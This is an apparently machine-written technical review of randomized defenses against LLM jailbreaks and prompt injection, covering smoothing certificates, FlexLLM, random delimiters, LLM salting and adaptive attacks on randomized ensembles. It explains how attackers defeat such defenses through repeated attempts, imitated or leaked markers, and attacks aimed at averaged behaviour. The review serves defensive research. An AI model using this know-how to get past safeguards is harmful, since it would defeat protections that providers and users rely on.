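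The inequality doesn't show that a is large. Lin and colleagues assume that a grows at least in proportion to the amount of damage, at a rate L that they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it can't ensure that a rises. Experiments are needed to find out whether damage and repair defeat a particular jailbreak. If an attacker finds a wording that survives both, a is small and the guarantee does not apply.

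### Proofs that hold for every change

A strict certificate has to cover every attack of a given size, including ones nobody has invented. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive such certificates for text in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. The easiest one to follow applies to smoothing that hides each token independently with probability β.

Suppose an attacker changes d tokens. All of them are hidden in a share β^d of the copies, and those copies are the same as for the original prompt. In the worst case the attacker gets the desired result in all the others. The smoothed detector's score after the attack is therefore at least

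g(x) − (1 − β^d)

Suppose the detector flags 99% of the copies of a harmful request, and each token has a 25% chance of being hidden in a copy. If an attacker changes any two tokens, both will be hidden in 6.25% of copies, so the detector will still flag at least 5.25% of copies.

A score of 5.25% would lose a majority vote. To guarantee that a majority vote stays correct when one token changes, the system has to hide at least half of all tokens, even if the detector is perfect on the unchanged prompt. The minimum rises to 71% for two changed tokens and 87% for five, which leaves few requests understandable.

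In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by training Llama 3 8B to recognize harmful requests from fragments. Their system keeps a random subset of the tokens in the user's request, hides the rest and takes a majority vote over several such subsets. With 70% of tokens kept, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the paper reports a certificate covering 14.6 changed tokens on average.

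The certificate does not follow from the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires the winning verdict's share of the copies to exceed the other verdict's share by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives a stricter threshold of 2(1 − ρ). The stricter threshold is correct. Suppose the system keeps 70% of tokens, so that a single changed token is visible in 70% of copies. If the model complied whenever it saw that token, most copies would comply and the defender would lose the vote. The paper describes a model with a hidden trigger of this kind. At this setting, the method therefore cannot certify even one changed token.

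Even the condition stated in the theorem would not give the reported figure. The researchers used 100,000 copies per prompt and 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy got the right verdict, that condition would certify at most seven tokens when the system keeps 70% of the tokens. The stricter condition certifies at most six when the system keeps only 10%, a setting for which the paper reports a median of 28. These errors do not affect the measured fall in GCG's success rate, but that result is evidence only about GCG and a few other attacks.

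### How large a change the certificates cover

Chen and colleagues avoided the limits of majority voting by using a very low threshold. Their system treats a prompt as harmful if g(x) is at least 0.0046%, or 46 flagged copies in a million. They built the detectors by instructing ordinary language models to label requests as safe or unsafe, and tested them on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They ran the detectors on a million altered copies of each request and calculated the certificate from a 99% lower confidence bound on g(x).

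The table gives the average number of changes, anywhere in the request, that the certificates cover. Each token or character had a 10% chance of being altered.

| Model used as detector | Replacing tokens | Hiding tokens | Replacing characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
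| Estimated limit from the request's meaning | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The figures in the first two columns are in tokens, and those in the last are in characters. For GPT-4o with token replacement, the average is 2.02 tokens.

The requests are short, so an attacker who can replace two tokens may be able to replace both the harmful action and its target. What remains may be a harmless request, which a detector should not flag. The last row comes from the researchers' count of how many tokens they would have to remove from each request to make it harmless, minus one. By this measure, the GPT-4o certificates are close to the largest that would make sense.

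The gap between the estimated limit and the best certificate is wider for longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the best certificate for Llama 3 8B covered 6.84. They attribute most of the gap to noise that treats all tokens alike and therefore often hides the important ones.

In another test, the attacker could change only the end of a prompt. The system added 20 repetitions of a padding string to the request, then randomly altered each token after the request's first 10 with a 25% probability. For Llama 3 8B, the certificates covered an average of 6.41 replaced tokens, or 6.57 when the system hid tokens instead. The sample size and threshold explain most of these averages. Under the formula for hidden tokens, even a detector that flagged all one million copies would get a certificate for only seven tokens.

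These certificates cover replaced tokens within a region of fixed length. They don't cover attacks that insert or delete tokens, which would shift everything that follows, or attacks that add a suffix of any length. Hiding more tokens increases the number of changes a certificate covers without making the system safer. When the system hides everything after the first 10 tokens, the certificate covers unlimited changes to the hidden part because the detector no longer receives it. A few words added there could turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

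The low threshold also takes a lot of computation. If g(x) is right at the threshold, a service would have to run the detector on about 100,000 copies of the prompt to have a 99% chance of flagging at least one. Certifying all the test prompts took about two weeks on eight high-end chips. At a threshold of 10% or 50%, which would need far fewer copies, the average certificate shrank to zero tokens. The threshold also has to be high enough not to flag ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues set it using harmless prompts, but they say this is not an independent estimate of how many false alarms users would see.

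A certificate for a detector does not extend to the answers a model writes. A detector's yes-or-no verdicts are easy to average, but there is no obvious way to average a hundred different essays. Chen and colleagues describe a way to apply the formula to answers by having a judge decide whether the answer to each altered copy is harmless. The threshold then becomes the guaranteed share of harmless answers. A threshold of 0.0046% is useful for a detector, since a few alarms are enough to block a request, but as a guarantee about answers it would allow 99.995% of them to be harmful. If the system hides only a tenth of the tokens, the formula can't guarantee that more than 10% of answers will be harmless after a single token is changed.

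### Random prompts and random answers

These proofs rely on random changes to the input, followed by an average or a vote, and none of them favors sampling over greedy decoding. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for "any deterministic or random function" as the base model. In SmoothLLM's proof, the only source of randomness is the choice of altered copies. A provider can therefore use greedy decoding on every copy and keep the whole guarantee, but gets none of it by sampling one answer to the unaltered prompt.

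Cheng and colleagues write that "deterministic LLMs have zero certified robustness against token substitution". In their formula, a "deterministic" model is one that reads the whole prompt with no tokens hidden. Such a model gets a certificate of zero whether it decodes greedily or samples. A zero means that this method can't prove the model is robust, not that every changed token will break it.

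The decoding rule can still affect how many copies get a harmless answer. Suppose the logit for refusal is 2 higher than the logit for compliance in every altered copy of an attack prompt. The model then refuses all the copies under greedy decoding and about 88% of them under sampling at T = 1. If compliance leads by 2 instead, it refuses none under greedy decoding and about 12% under sampling. A vote over 10 copies removes most of the randomness that sampling introduces. Under either rule, the attack then fails more than 99.9% of the time in the first example and less than 1% of the time in the second.

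The same would happen if a provider sampled several answers to the original prompt and took a vote. The vote would protect against an unlucky draw when q is small, but not against a suffix that raises q above one half, because every answer would come from the prompt containing that suffix.

Smoothing is deterministic in principle, because g(x) is one fixed number for a given prompt. Randomness comes in only because nobody can run the model on every possible copy. This randomness has the familiar drawback that an attacker can try again. If SmoothLLM stops a prompt 99.4% of the time and draws new copies for each request, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 45% chance of getting past it at least once. A provider could prevent this by computing the copies from the prompt and a secret key, so that the same prompt always produces the same copies. The attacker would then have to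 change the prompt to get a new draw. The key has to stay secret, since someone who knew which characters would change could design a suffix around them.

### What sampling guarantees on its own

Sampling does give one guarantee that greedy decoding lacks. Suppose a change to the prompt raises or lowers each token's score by at most d. In the softmax formula, the numerator e^(s/T) for a given token then changes by at most a factor of e^(d/T). The denominator is a sum of such terms, so it also changes by at most that factor. If one goes up while the other goes down, the token's probability changes by at most a factor of

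e^(2d/T)

For d = 0.5, the factor is about 2.7 at T = 1 and 7.4 at T = 0.5. It grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, so the formula gives no guarantee for greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding is stable in a different way, because no change of this size can displace a token that leads all the others by more than 2d. The next table shows both effects in the two-outcome model. In each row, the attacker lowers refusal's lead by 1, the most that d = 0.5 allows, and the figures are the chance of a compliant answer before and after the change.

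| Refusal's lead | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 3 | 0 → 0 | under 0.1% → 0.2% | 1.8% → 4.7% | 11.9% → 18.2% |
| 0.8 → −0.2 | 0 → 100% | 16.8% → 59.9% | 31.0% → 55.0% | 40.1% → 52.5% |

When a model is only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply, sampling limits the damage from an attack, but it already allows many harmful answers before the attack. When refusal is much more likely, greedy decoding is safer both before and after the attack.

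The guarantee weakens quickly over a longer answer because the factors for its tokens multiply. Over n tokens, the factor is at most e^(2dn/T), and this also applies to the harmful probability q if the scores move by at most d at every step. For d = 0.5 and T = 1, the maximum factor over ten tokens is about 22,000, so an attack can raise a q of one in a million to 2.2% at most. For a 20-token answer with the same initial q, the limit on q is above 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the attack.

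Top-p and top-k sampling remove even the guarantee for a single token. With top-p at 0.9 and T = 1, the complying token is eliminated when the refusal token's logit is 2.3 higher. If the attacker reduces that lead to 1.3, the complying token's probability rises from zero to 21%, so no finite factor can bound the change.

The formula e^(2d/T) also appears in differential privacy, a branch of computer science that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of every result by at most a factor of e^ε. One standard way to achieve this is the exponential mechanism. It gives each possible result a score u and chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to

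e^(εu / (2Δ))

where Δ is the most that one person's record can change any score. This is softmax sampling at a temperature of T = 2Δ/ε. With Δ = d, ε equals 2d/T, and the guarantee is the one derived above. In differential privacy, too, the ε values of successive choices add up, so ten tokens at ε = 1 give ε = 10. Smoothing has roots in the same field. Cohen and colleagues note that its inventors first proposed it under the name PixelDP, with DP standing for differential privacy.

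People who use the exponential mechanism design the scores so that Δ is small and known, but training a language model doesn't limit how far a suffix can move its scores, and attackers search for suffixes that move them a long way. A provider could impose a limit by restricting all the scores to a narrow range. To guarantee d = 0.5 for every possible change to the prompt, the highest and lowest scores would have to be within 0.5 of each other. At T = 1, the most probable token would then be only 1.65 times as probable as the least probable one, and the model would produce nearly random words.

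## Changing settings, prompts or models between requests

Smoothing alters copies of the prompt. A provider can instead change the system that answers the prompt, so an attack that worked on one request may fail on the next. Security engineers call this a moving-target defense.

The idea comes from network security, where it is called moving-target defense. In 2009, during its National Cyber Leap Year, the US government asked the technical community for ideas that could change the contest between attackers and defenders, and received 238 responses. NITRD, a federal computing research program that helped run the effort, lists moving-target defense among the five most promising categories and gives its aim as "attacks only work once if at all".

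*Finding Focus in the Blur of Moving-Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues, 2014) describes three ways to pursue this aim. Defenders can randomize parts of a system to make an attack less likely to succeed, keep changing the system to shorten the time an attack stays useful, or make otherwise identical systems differ to limit the damage from a large-scale attack. The most widely used technique places the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses in memory, and Windows, Linux and Mac OS all adopted it in the 2000s. Another sends each web request to a server chosen at random from a pool of servers that run different software.

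Okhravi and colleagues also warn that moving between platforms can help the attacker. Variety makes an attack harder if it has to break every platform in the pool, but easier if a brief success on any one of them is enough.

### What random switching can achieve

A provider of a language model can vary the decoding settings, the system prompt, the weights or the choice of model. In each case, let w₁, w₂ and so on be the probabilities with which the provider uses each configuration, and q₁, q₂ and so on the harmful probabilities of one prompt under them. A single attempt then succeeds with probability

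w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

With random switching, the probability of a harmful response is an average over the configurations, so it can't be lower than the probability under the configuration that best resists the prompt. Random switching is useful when different attacks break different configurations. Suppose one prompt always breaks system prompt A and never B, and another does the reverse. If a provider always uses A, the first prompt always succeeds. Choosing between A and B with equal probability limits each prompt to a 50% success rate.

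How often the provider switches also matters. The table shows an attack prompt that works with one of ten equally likely system prompts under greedy decoding.

| Attacker's goal | New random choice for each request | One random choice for each deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single try | 10% | 10% |
| At least one success in 20 tries | 88% | 10% |
| Five successes in a row | 0.001% | 10% |

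Changing the settings, prompt or model on every request stops an attacker who needs the same attack prompt to keep working, but helps one who needs only a single harmful answer and can keep trying. If each deployment keeps one configuration, repeating the attack prompt gains nothing, though a tenth of deployments stay vulnerable. An attacker who can reach many deployments gets a new chance with each one.

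### FlexLLM and random decoding settings

Chen, Guo and Yan (2024), in *FlexLLM*, proposed a moving-target defense for developers who use a model through a company's interface and can change only its decoding settings and system prompt. In the setup stage, their algorithm lists 3,990 combinations of temperature (0.1 to 1.0), top-p (0.7 to 1.0), top-k (10 to 500) and maximum answer length. Greedy decoding is not among them. The algorithm runs every combination on harmful prompts from AdvBench and counts how often the answer contains "I'm sorry". Each combination then gets the weight

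1 / (number of refusals + 1)

The service adds settings similar to the original ones, then draws a combination for each request according to these weights. It also uses a pool of system prompts. ChatGPT produced them by rewording a standard prompt, and the researchers tested them on AdvBench.

As printed, the formula wrongly favors settings that refuse fewer harmful prompts. A combination that refused 49 of them gets a weight of 1/50, while one that never refused gets a weight of 1, so the service would use the second fifty times as often. The defense's stated goal is to refuse jailbreaks, but the paper's description of the algorithm treats refusals as a sign of overly cautious settings. The researchers may have run a different version from the one they printed.

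Chen and colleagues tested the defense on five open models with 7 billion parameters. They used four attacks, with prompts that an earlier project had prepared for 50 harmful requests. On Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama 2, the attacks' average success rate fell from 33% to 15%. Rates on the other models were already low. They fell from 9% to 3% on Vicuna and from 3% to 1% on Llama 2, and were zero on Guanaco and Falcon even without the defense. The paper also highlights a reduction from 74% to 0%, but the 74% is an attack's success rate against a competing defense. With no defense, the same attack succeeded 10% of the time.

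Even the result for Dolphin depends on a baseline that favors the defense. Another table in the paper shows that the 33% applies to attackers who had first searched for the decoding settings that worked best for them. Without that search, the four attacks averaged 20% on the undefended model. A provider that fixes its own settings already prevents the search, so 20% is the fairer comparison. With about 200 attack prompts in all, a fall from 20% to 15% could be due to chance. Both tables also list the defended results as 32%, 10%, 16% and 0%, in that order, but they list the attacks in different orders, so at least one table is probably mislabeled.

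An ablation removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. This one compared the full defense with two alternatives, one using a fixed decoding setting and the other using a random setting for each run. The next table shows the results averaged over the four attacks.

| Model | Fixed setting | Random setting | Full defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
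| Guanaco | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Random settings did about as well as a fixed setting, except on Falcon. PAIR, for example, succeeded on Vicuna 24% of the time under both, and on Dolphin 66% of the time with random settings and 64% with a fixed one. So most of the full defense's improvement must come from selecting settings and system prompts, and a provider could select a good combination once and keep it.

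Chen and colleagues compared versions that varied only the decoding settings or only the system prompt, but they measured speed and fluency, not safety. The system prompt is more likely to have caused the improvement, since it mattered far more than temperature for one of the attacks that Park and colleagues tested. The size of the improvement is uncertain because attacks in the ablation sometimes succeeded on Guanaco and Falcon under both simpler settings, while the main results show no successful attacks on those models even without a defense.

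The two-outcome model shows why drawing a temperature at random does so little. When refusal leads by 2, q is 1.8% at T = 0.5 and 11.9% at T = 1, so a provider that switches evenly between them averages 6.9%. When compliance leads by 2, the figures are 98.2%, 88.1% and 93.1%. Switching is therefore less safe than staying at T = 0.5 in the first case and at T = 1 in the second.

An attacker who resends the prompt gets a new temperature each time. If refusal is ahead by 2 logits, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 30% at a fixed T = 0.5 and 76% when the temperature changes each time. The FlexLLM experiments did not test repeated attempts. Some leading hosted models now reject or ignore decoding settings, so only the companies running them could use the decoding part of the method on those models.

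### Choosing among several models' answers

Two of the same researchers had earlier varied the model itself. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) sent each prompt to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and several versions of Llama 2. Their system scored each answer for quality, marking down refusals and answers unrelated to the question, and subtracted a penalty for toxicity. It then returned one at random from the answers that scored above a threshold.

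The researchers tested only four attack prompts. The most successful one got harmful answers from three of the eight models, two others each got them from one model, and the last got none. With the defense, the researchers report no harmful answers and no refusals.

The absence of harmful answers is due entirely to the filter, because the random choice can't explain it. Without the filter, choosing at random among the eight answers would return a harmful one 37.5% of the time for the worst prompt. If the filter removes every harmful answer, the rate is 0% however the system chooses among the rest. Chen and colleagues did not test either part without the other, so this conclusion rests on arithmetic.

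Random choice matters only when the filter makes a mistake. For the worst prompt, three models gave harmful answers, one refused and four gave useful answers. If the filter missed one harmful answer and kept the four useful ones, a random choice among those five would return the harmful one 20% of the time. If the models and the filter behaved the same way each time, someone who sent the prompt ten times would have an 89% chance of receiving the harmful answer at least once. A system that always returned the highest-scoring answer would return the harmful one either every time or never.

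Four prompts are also too few to estimate well how often the system fails. If it answered each prompt once, four harmless answers are compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The absence of refusals is also not clearly an advantage, because the system should refuse some harmful requests.

### Random markers against prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model should treat only as data. Developers often place markers around such text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. If the markers never change, an attacker who learns them can imitate the closing marker to make the text after it seem to come from the developer.

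Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, therefore choose a random pair of markers for each request from a list of 84. Consider an attacker who knows a list of n pairs and guesses one. If an attack with a wrong guess still succeeds with average probability P, the total chance of success is

1/n + (n − 1)/n × P

With 84 pairs and P = 5%, the researchers' upper estimate for their list, this comes to 6.1%. Only 1.2 percentage points come from correct guesses, so a much longer list would barely help, while markers that work more reliably on the model would help a great deal. But repeated attempts make a correct guess more likely. Even if only a correct guess worked, an attacker would have a 70% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

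Wang and colleagues ran 1,200 attacks five times each on four models. The average success rate per attempt was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. They did not report the share of attacks that succeeded at least once in five tries, which for Llama could be anywhere from 8.2%, if the same attacks succeeded every time, to 41%, if no attack succeeded twice. They also did not compare random markers with one good pair that stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection comes from randomness.

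The method can also choose the system prompt's wording at random, but another of the researchers' experiments suggests that always using the best wording would be safer. They tested five wordings on GPT-3.5 with the same list of markers, and the attacks' success rate ranged from 21% with the best wording to 95% with the worst. Choosing among the five at random would give an average of 47%. In the main experiment, the researchers used only the best wording.

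In a follow-up, *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) generated new markers for every request, because a pair that leaks from a fixed list can appear again later. They also sent the same attack text many times, which gives a direct estimate of its chance of success per request. One attack, which combined disguised spelling with an appeal to urgency, succeeded on Llama 3.3 70B in 88 of 100 runs with the fixed list and 38 of 100 with new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 45 and 38, a difference that was not statistically significant.

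The improvement on Llama probably did not come from unpredictability. The attack text was the same in every run and the model never revealed a marker, so the attacker had no marker to reuse. The new markers also differed in style, since all were long strings labeled "BEGIN" and "END", a format that Wang and colleagues had found especially effective. Testing one unchanging pair in this style would show whether new markers are needed. At a 38% success rate per request, an attacker who sends this text five times still has a 91% chance of at least one success.

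New markers did have a clear advantage against leaks. One attack made Llama reveal its markers in 47% of runs with the fixed list and in none with new ones. Another attack, which asked the model to repeat its markers, worked every time under both methods, but an attacker can't reuse leaked markers on the next request if they are new each time.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a better test of whether secrecy matters. In these attacks, an outsider writes text that imitates trusted data, such as the label that identifies a button on a web page. The defense adds a random six-character tag to the real labels. The researchers tested it on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, against attackers who did not know the tag and attackers who had guessed it correctly.

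| Type of data | No defense | Random tag, attacker doesn't know it | Random tag, attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 33–100% | 0% | 60–100% |
| Structured records (JSON) | 31–43% | 0–3% | 0–3% |

On web pages, the protection depended on the attacker not knowing the tag, but for structured records, knowing it made almost no difference. The most likely reason the model was still protected is that, for these records only, the researchers told it to trust only fields with the right tag. If so, a fixed tag might have worked just as well.

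A secret tag also resists repeated guessing much better than a list of 84 markers. If each of the six characters can be any lowercase letter or digit, there are about 2.2 billion possible tags, and 1,000 guesses have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, already uses random labels of this kind. The defense needs no sampling, so a provider can combine it with greedy decoding.

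It worked less well in working agents than in these narrow tests. In simulated office, banking and travel tasks with GPT-5.2, 49% of the attacks succeeded without an added defense. The only defense tested that stopped them all was a strict version of a system that tracks where each piece of data came from. Each of the others, including random tags, let through at least 22%.

### Making deployments differ

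Many companies build products on the same few models, so one jailbreak may work on all of them. In *Locking it down*, Vörös compares this to an old weakness in password storage. Websites store a scrambled version of each password, and attackers can prepare a table of common passwords and their scrambled forms to use against many sites. Adding a different random string, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it makes the table useless.

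Vörös, a researcher at the security company Sophos, presented a similar method for language models, LLM salting, in October 2025. It builds on earlier research that found a "refusal direction" in models' internal activations, which is the average difference between how a model represents harmful and harmless requests. Salting briefly retrains the model, rewarding the usual good answers and refusals while penalizing activations that point in the original refusal direction when the request is harmful. The model should still refuse, but through different internal activity than existing attacks suppress.

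The test used 300 GCG prompts for each of two models, all of which worked on the unmodified versions. After salting, 2.75% of them still worked on Llama 2 7B and 1.35% on Vicuna 7B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. Ordinary retraining on the same data, or a different system prompt, left about 40 to 60% of the attacks working on Llama 2. The training data included harmful requests from AdvBench, the source of the test prompts, so training on similar requests could explain some of the improvement. It does not explain the large gap between salting and ordinary retraining, because both used the same data.

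The results cover only old GCG prompts, whose suffixes are fragile. Vörös names AutoDAN and TAP as attacks still to test. The results also don't show how well the salted models would resist prompts designed against them. But a salted model does not change between requests, so repeating a prompt gives an attacker no new draws, and the provider can use greedy decoding without making old attacks work again.

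The comparison with passwords is also incomplete, because password salts are random and differ between users, while this training procedure pushes every copy of a model away from the same refusal direction. Two companies that salted the same model might end up with similar versions, and an attack developed on one could then work on the other. To check this, researchers would have to salt several copies separately and test the attacks that succeed on each copy against the others.

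## Whether randomness stops attackers who plan for it

Researchers often test a randomized defense with attack prompts that were not designed to beat it. The tests of FlexLLM, for example, used prompts from an earlier project. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows how the defense works and designs the attack against it. Researchers usually assume that this attacker knows everything about the system, including the probability of each random choice, but not the outcome of the next one.

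### A game with two configurations

In the earlier case of two configurations, A and B, one attack prompt always breaks only A and another always breaks only B. This time the attacker has both prompts. The table shows the chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

| Provider's choice | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration, known to the attacker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
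| One configuration, kept secret | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| New random choice for each request | 50% | 75% | 97% |

If the provider always uses A or always uses B, keeping the choice secret protects it only once, because after a failed attempt the attacker knows to use the other prompt. If the provider instead chooses at random for each request, with equal probability, a failure doesn't help the attacker predict the next choice, and the chance of success within k tries is 1 − (1/2)^k. The provider should use A and B equally often because otherwise the attacker would send the prompt that breaks the more common one.

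If a single prompt breaks both configurations, the attacker succeeds on the first try in every row, and randomness gives no protection. A provider that wants to switch at random therefore has to know whether such a prompt exists, and checking that known attacks on A fail on B is not enough to rule one out.

Choosing a model at random can protect against attacks on any one model but fail against an attack designed for all of them. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) tested this with three image classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Small changes to images that fooled one classifier completely left each of the others about 87% accurate. Against such an attack, a random choice among the three should be right about 58% of the time (two thirds of 87%). An attack designed against all three at once cut the accuracy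 of the random choice to 14.9%.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula for what random choice gains. They name it after matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. For each request, let V be the probability of drawing a configuration that some prompt can break, and let S be the highest probability of success that any single prompt can reach. The "matching penny gap" is V − S, and

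risk of the random choice = average risk of the configurations − average gap

where the risk is the attacker's average success rate with the best single attempt on each request.

Suppose an attacker can break A on 40% of requests and B on 60%. With an even split, the average risk is 50%. On a request where different prompts break A and B but no prompt breaks both, V is 1, S is 1/2 and the gap is 1/2. If 30% of requests are like this, the random choice has a risk of 35%, slightly below the 40% from always using A. If only 10% are, the risk is 45%, and always using A would be safer. Adding a weaker configuration for variety can therefore make a system less safe.

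### Whether the best defense has to be random

Much of the theory concerns image classifiers, which attackers fool by changing images slightly. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treated this as a game between a classifier with two labels and an attacker who incurs a small penalty for each change. They proved that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are each the best reply to the other, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. If a defender retrains the classifier against the best attack, a different attack becomes the best one.

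They also proved that a random mixture can beat any fixed classifier in the worst case. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one that is the best reply to attacks on the first. In the paper's illustration, which uses a handful of points, the original classifier is open to 8 successful attacks. Retraining it prevents 5 of them but creates 4 new ones, leaving 7. Mixing two classifiers evenly leaves 2 attacks that always work and 9 that work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

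Mixed Nash equilibria, in which players choose their strategies at random, are easier to find. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that if both sides can randomize, they always have random strategies that are approximately best replies to each other.

Pinot and colleagues' mixture also did well in their own tests. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it was right 55% of the time under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images. Dbouk and Shanbhag then showed that the test had used the wrong attack. It looked for changes that hurt the two classifiers on average, which can produce a compromise that fools neither. In their replication with one type of network, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under that kind of attack but 40.7% under one designed for mixtures, compared with 45.7% for the single classifier.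 The mixture was also less accurate than the single classifier on the four other types of network they tested. When they varied how often the mixture used each classifier, they got the best result by using the first one all the time.

For problems with two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that some deterministic classifier is always at least as robust as a given random one. The two-configuration game shows why if A and B are filters that either block or allow a request. Instead of picking one at random, the provider could run both and block the request if either filter would, or only if both would. The first rule blocks both of the attacker's prompts, and the second allows both. Picking a filter at random lets through 50%, which is the average of the two rules, so at least one of the rules must do as well or better. The general proof applies the same argument to every possible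 threshold for blocking.

The errors counted in the proof include false alarms as well as missed attacks. Blocking a request whenever either filter flags it blocks more harmless requests, so it is not always the better rule. It also requires running both filters on every request. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes random choice as the alternative that takes less computation, since only one model has to run.

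The same argument covers a model's choice between refusing and complying. Suppose the model gives refusal a probability of 30% on attack prompts and 2% on ordinary requests. Sampling at T = 1 complies with 70% of the attacks and refuses 2% of the ordinary requests. Greedy decoding complies with everything. A provider could instead refuse whenever refusal has a probability above 10%. This rule is also deterministic, but in this example it stops every attack and refuses no ordinary requests. An attacker who knew the rule would have to raise the logit for compliance about 2.2 above the logit for refusal, whereas any lead is enough under greedy decoding. The theorem's guarantee that some deterministic rule matches sampling is therefore no reason to think that greedy decoding does. In practice, a provider using such a rule would have to add up the probabilities of the many ways a refusal can begin.

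Pinot and colleagues also studied two labels, yet found that randomness helps. The results are compatible because their attacker incurs a penalty for each change, so an attack that works only some of the time may not be worth making, while Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' attacker incurs none. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' two-label result also does not extend to more labels. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed examples with three or more labels in which the best random classifier is significantly more robust than the best deterministic one. A safety filter usually has two labels, so for filters at least, the theory gives a provider little reason to prefer randomness unless computing is scarce or attackers incur a penalty for each change.

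### How randomness hides a weakness from a test

A random defense, like sampling, makes it hard for attackers who improve a prompt step by step to tell which changes help. Suppose a change to a prompt lowers refusal's lead over compliance by 0.2, while the defense's random alterations vary that lead with a standard deviation of 1. If a tester compares one run of each version, the more effective prompt will look worse about 44% of the time. The search will then often keep the worse prompt, and the tester may conclude that the system is robust.

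The average over all the random alterations, however, is fixed for each version of the prompt, and anyone who can run the system often enough can estimate it. In this example, detecting the improvement would take about 390 runs of each version, at the same conventional error rates as in the earlier comparison of prompts. An attack that aims at the average therefore has a deterministic target, and randomness only increases the number of runs needed for each step.

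*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this principle to defeat random image defenses. The researchers examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference that year, whose papers claimed they could resist attackers with full access. Seven of the defenses worked by making the signals that guide an attack missing, misleading or random. When the researchers corrected for this, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed in part. Accuracy fell to 0% both for a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network and for one that randomly transformed each image.

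A test that takes randomness into account can still overstate a defense if it averages the wrong quantity. Dbouk and Shanbhag criticized the earlier test for averaging the classifiers' training losses, which measure how far each classifier is from the right label, when the attacker's goal was to fool as many classifiers as possible.

Token sampling hides even less from an attacker than random changes to the prompt do. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the probability of a compliant opening directly, so GCG works without sampling any answers.

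In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether randomness itself makes three image defenses more robust. They used the same random noise for every prediction and left everything else unchanged. For smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once each prediction combined five noisy copies of the image. For a defense that adds noise and then moves the image towards what is typical according to the model, the two versions had nearly identical robustness at every setting.

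The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% when the noise never changed. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the original accuracy. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise, which is a deterministic step. But 21 points of accuracy depended on varying the noise. The experiment doesn't show whether the variation made successful attacks rarer or only harder for that attack to find.

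*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes another way to make a defense deterministic, besides fixing one noise pattern. The defense draws several sets of random choices in advance and always takes a majority vote over the same sets. The paper recommends this for critical decisions, where the same input should always get the same label.

### Attacks designed for defended language models

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, which also contains the GPT-4o certificates, has the clearest comparison for language models. Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG that adds a suffix to the request and accounts for the whole defended system. They ran it on 50 AdvBench requests against three open models. The four deterministic defenses were a filter that blocks improbable text and three methods that add protective wording to the prompt. The table shows the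 share of requests the system still refused.

| Defense | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four deterministic defenses | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Randomly replacing tokens | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Randomly hiding tokens | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |

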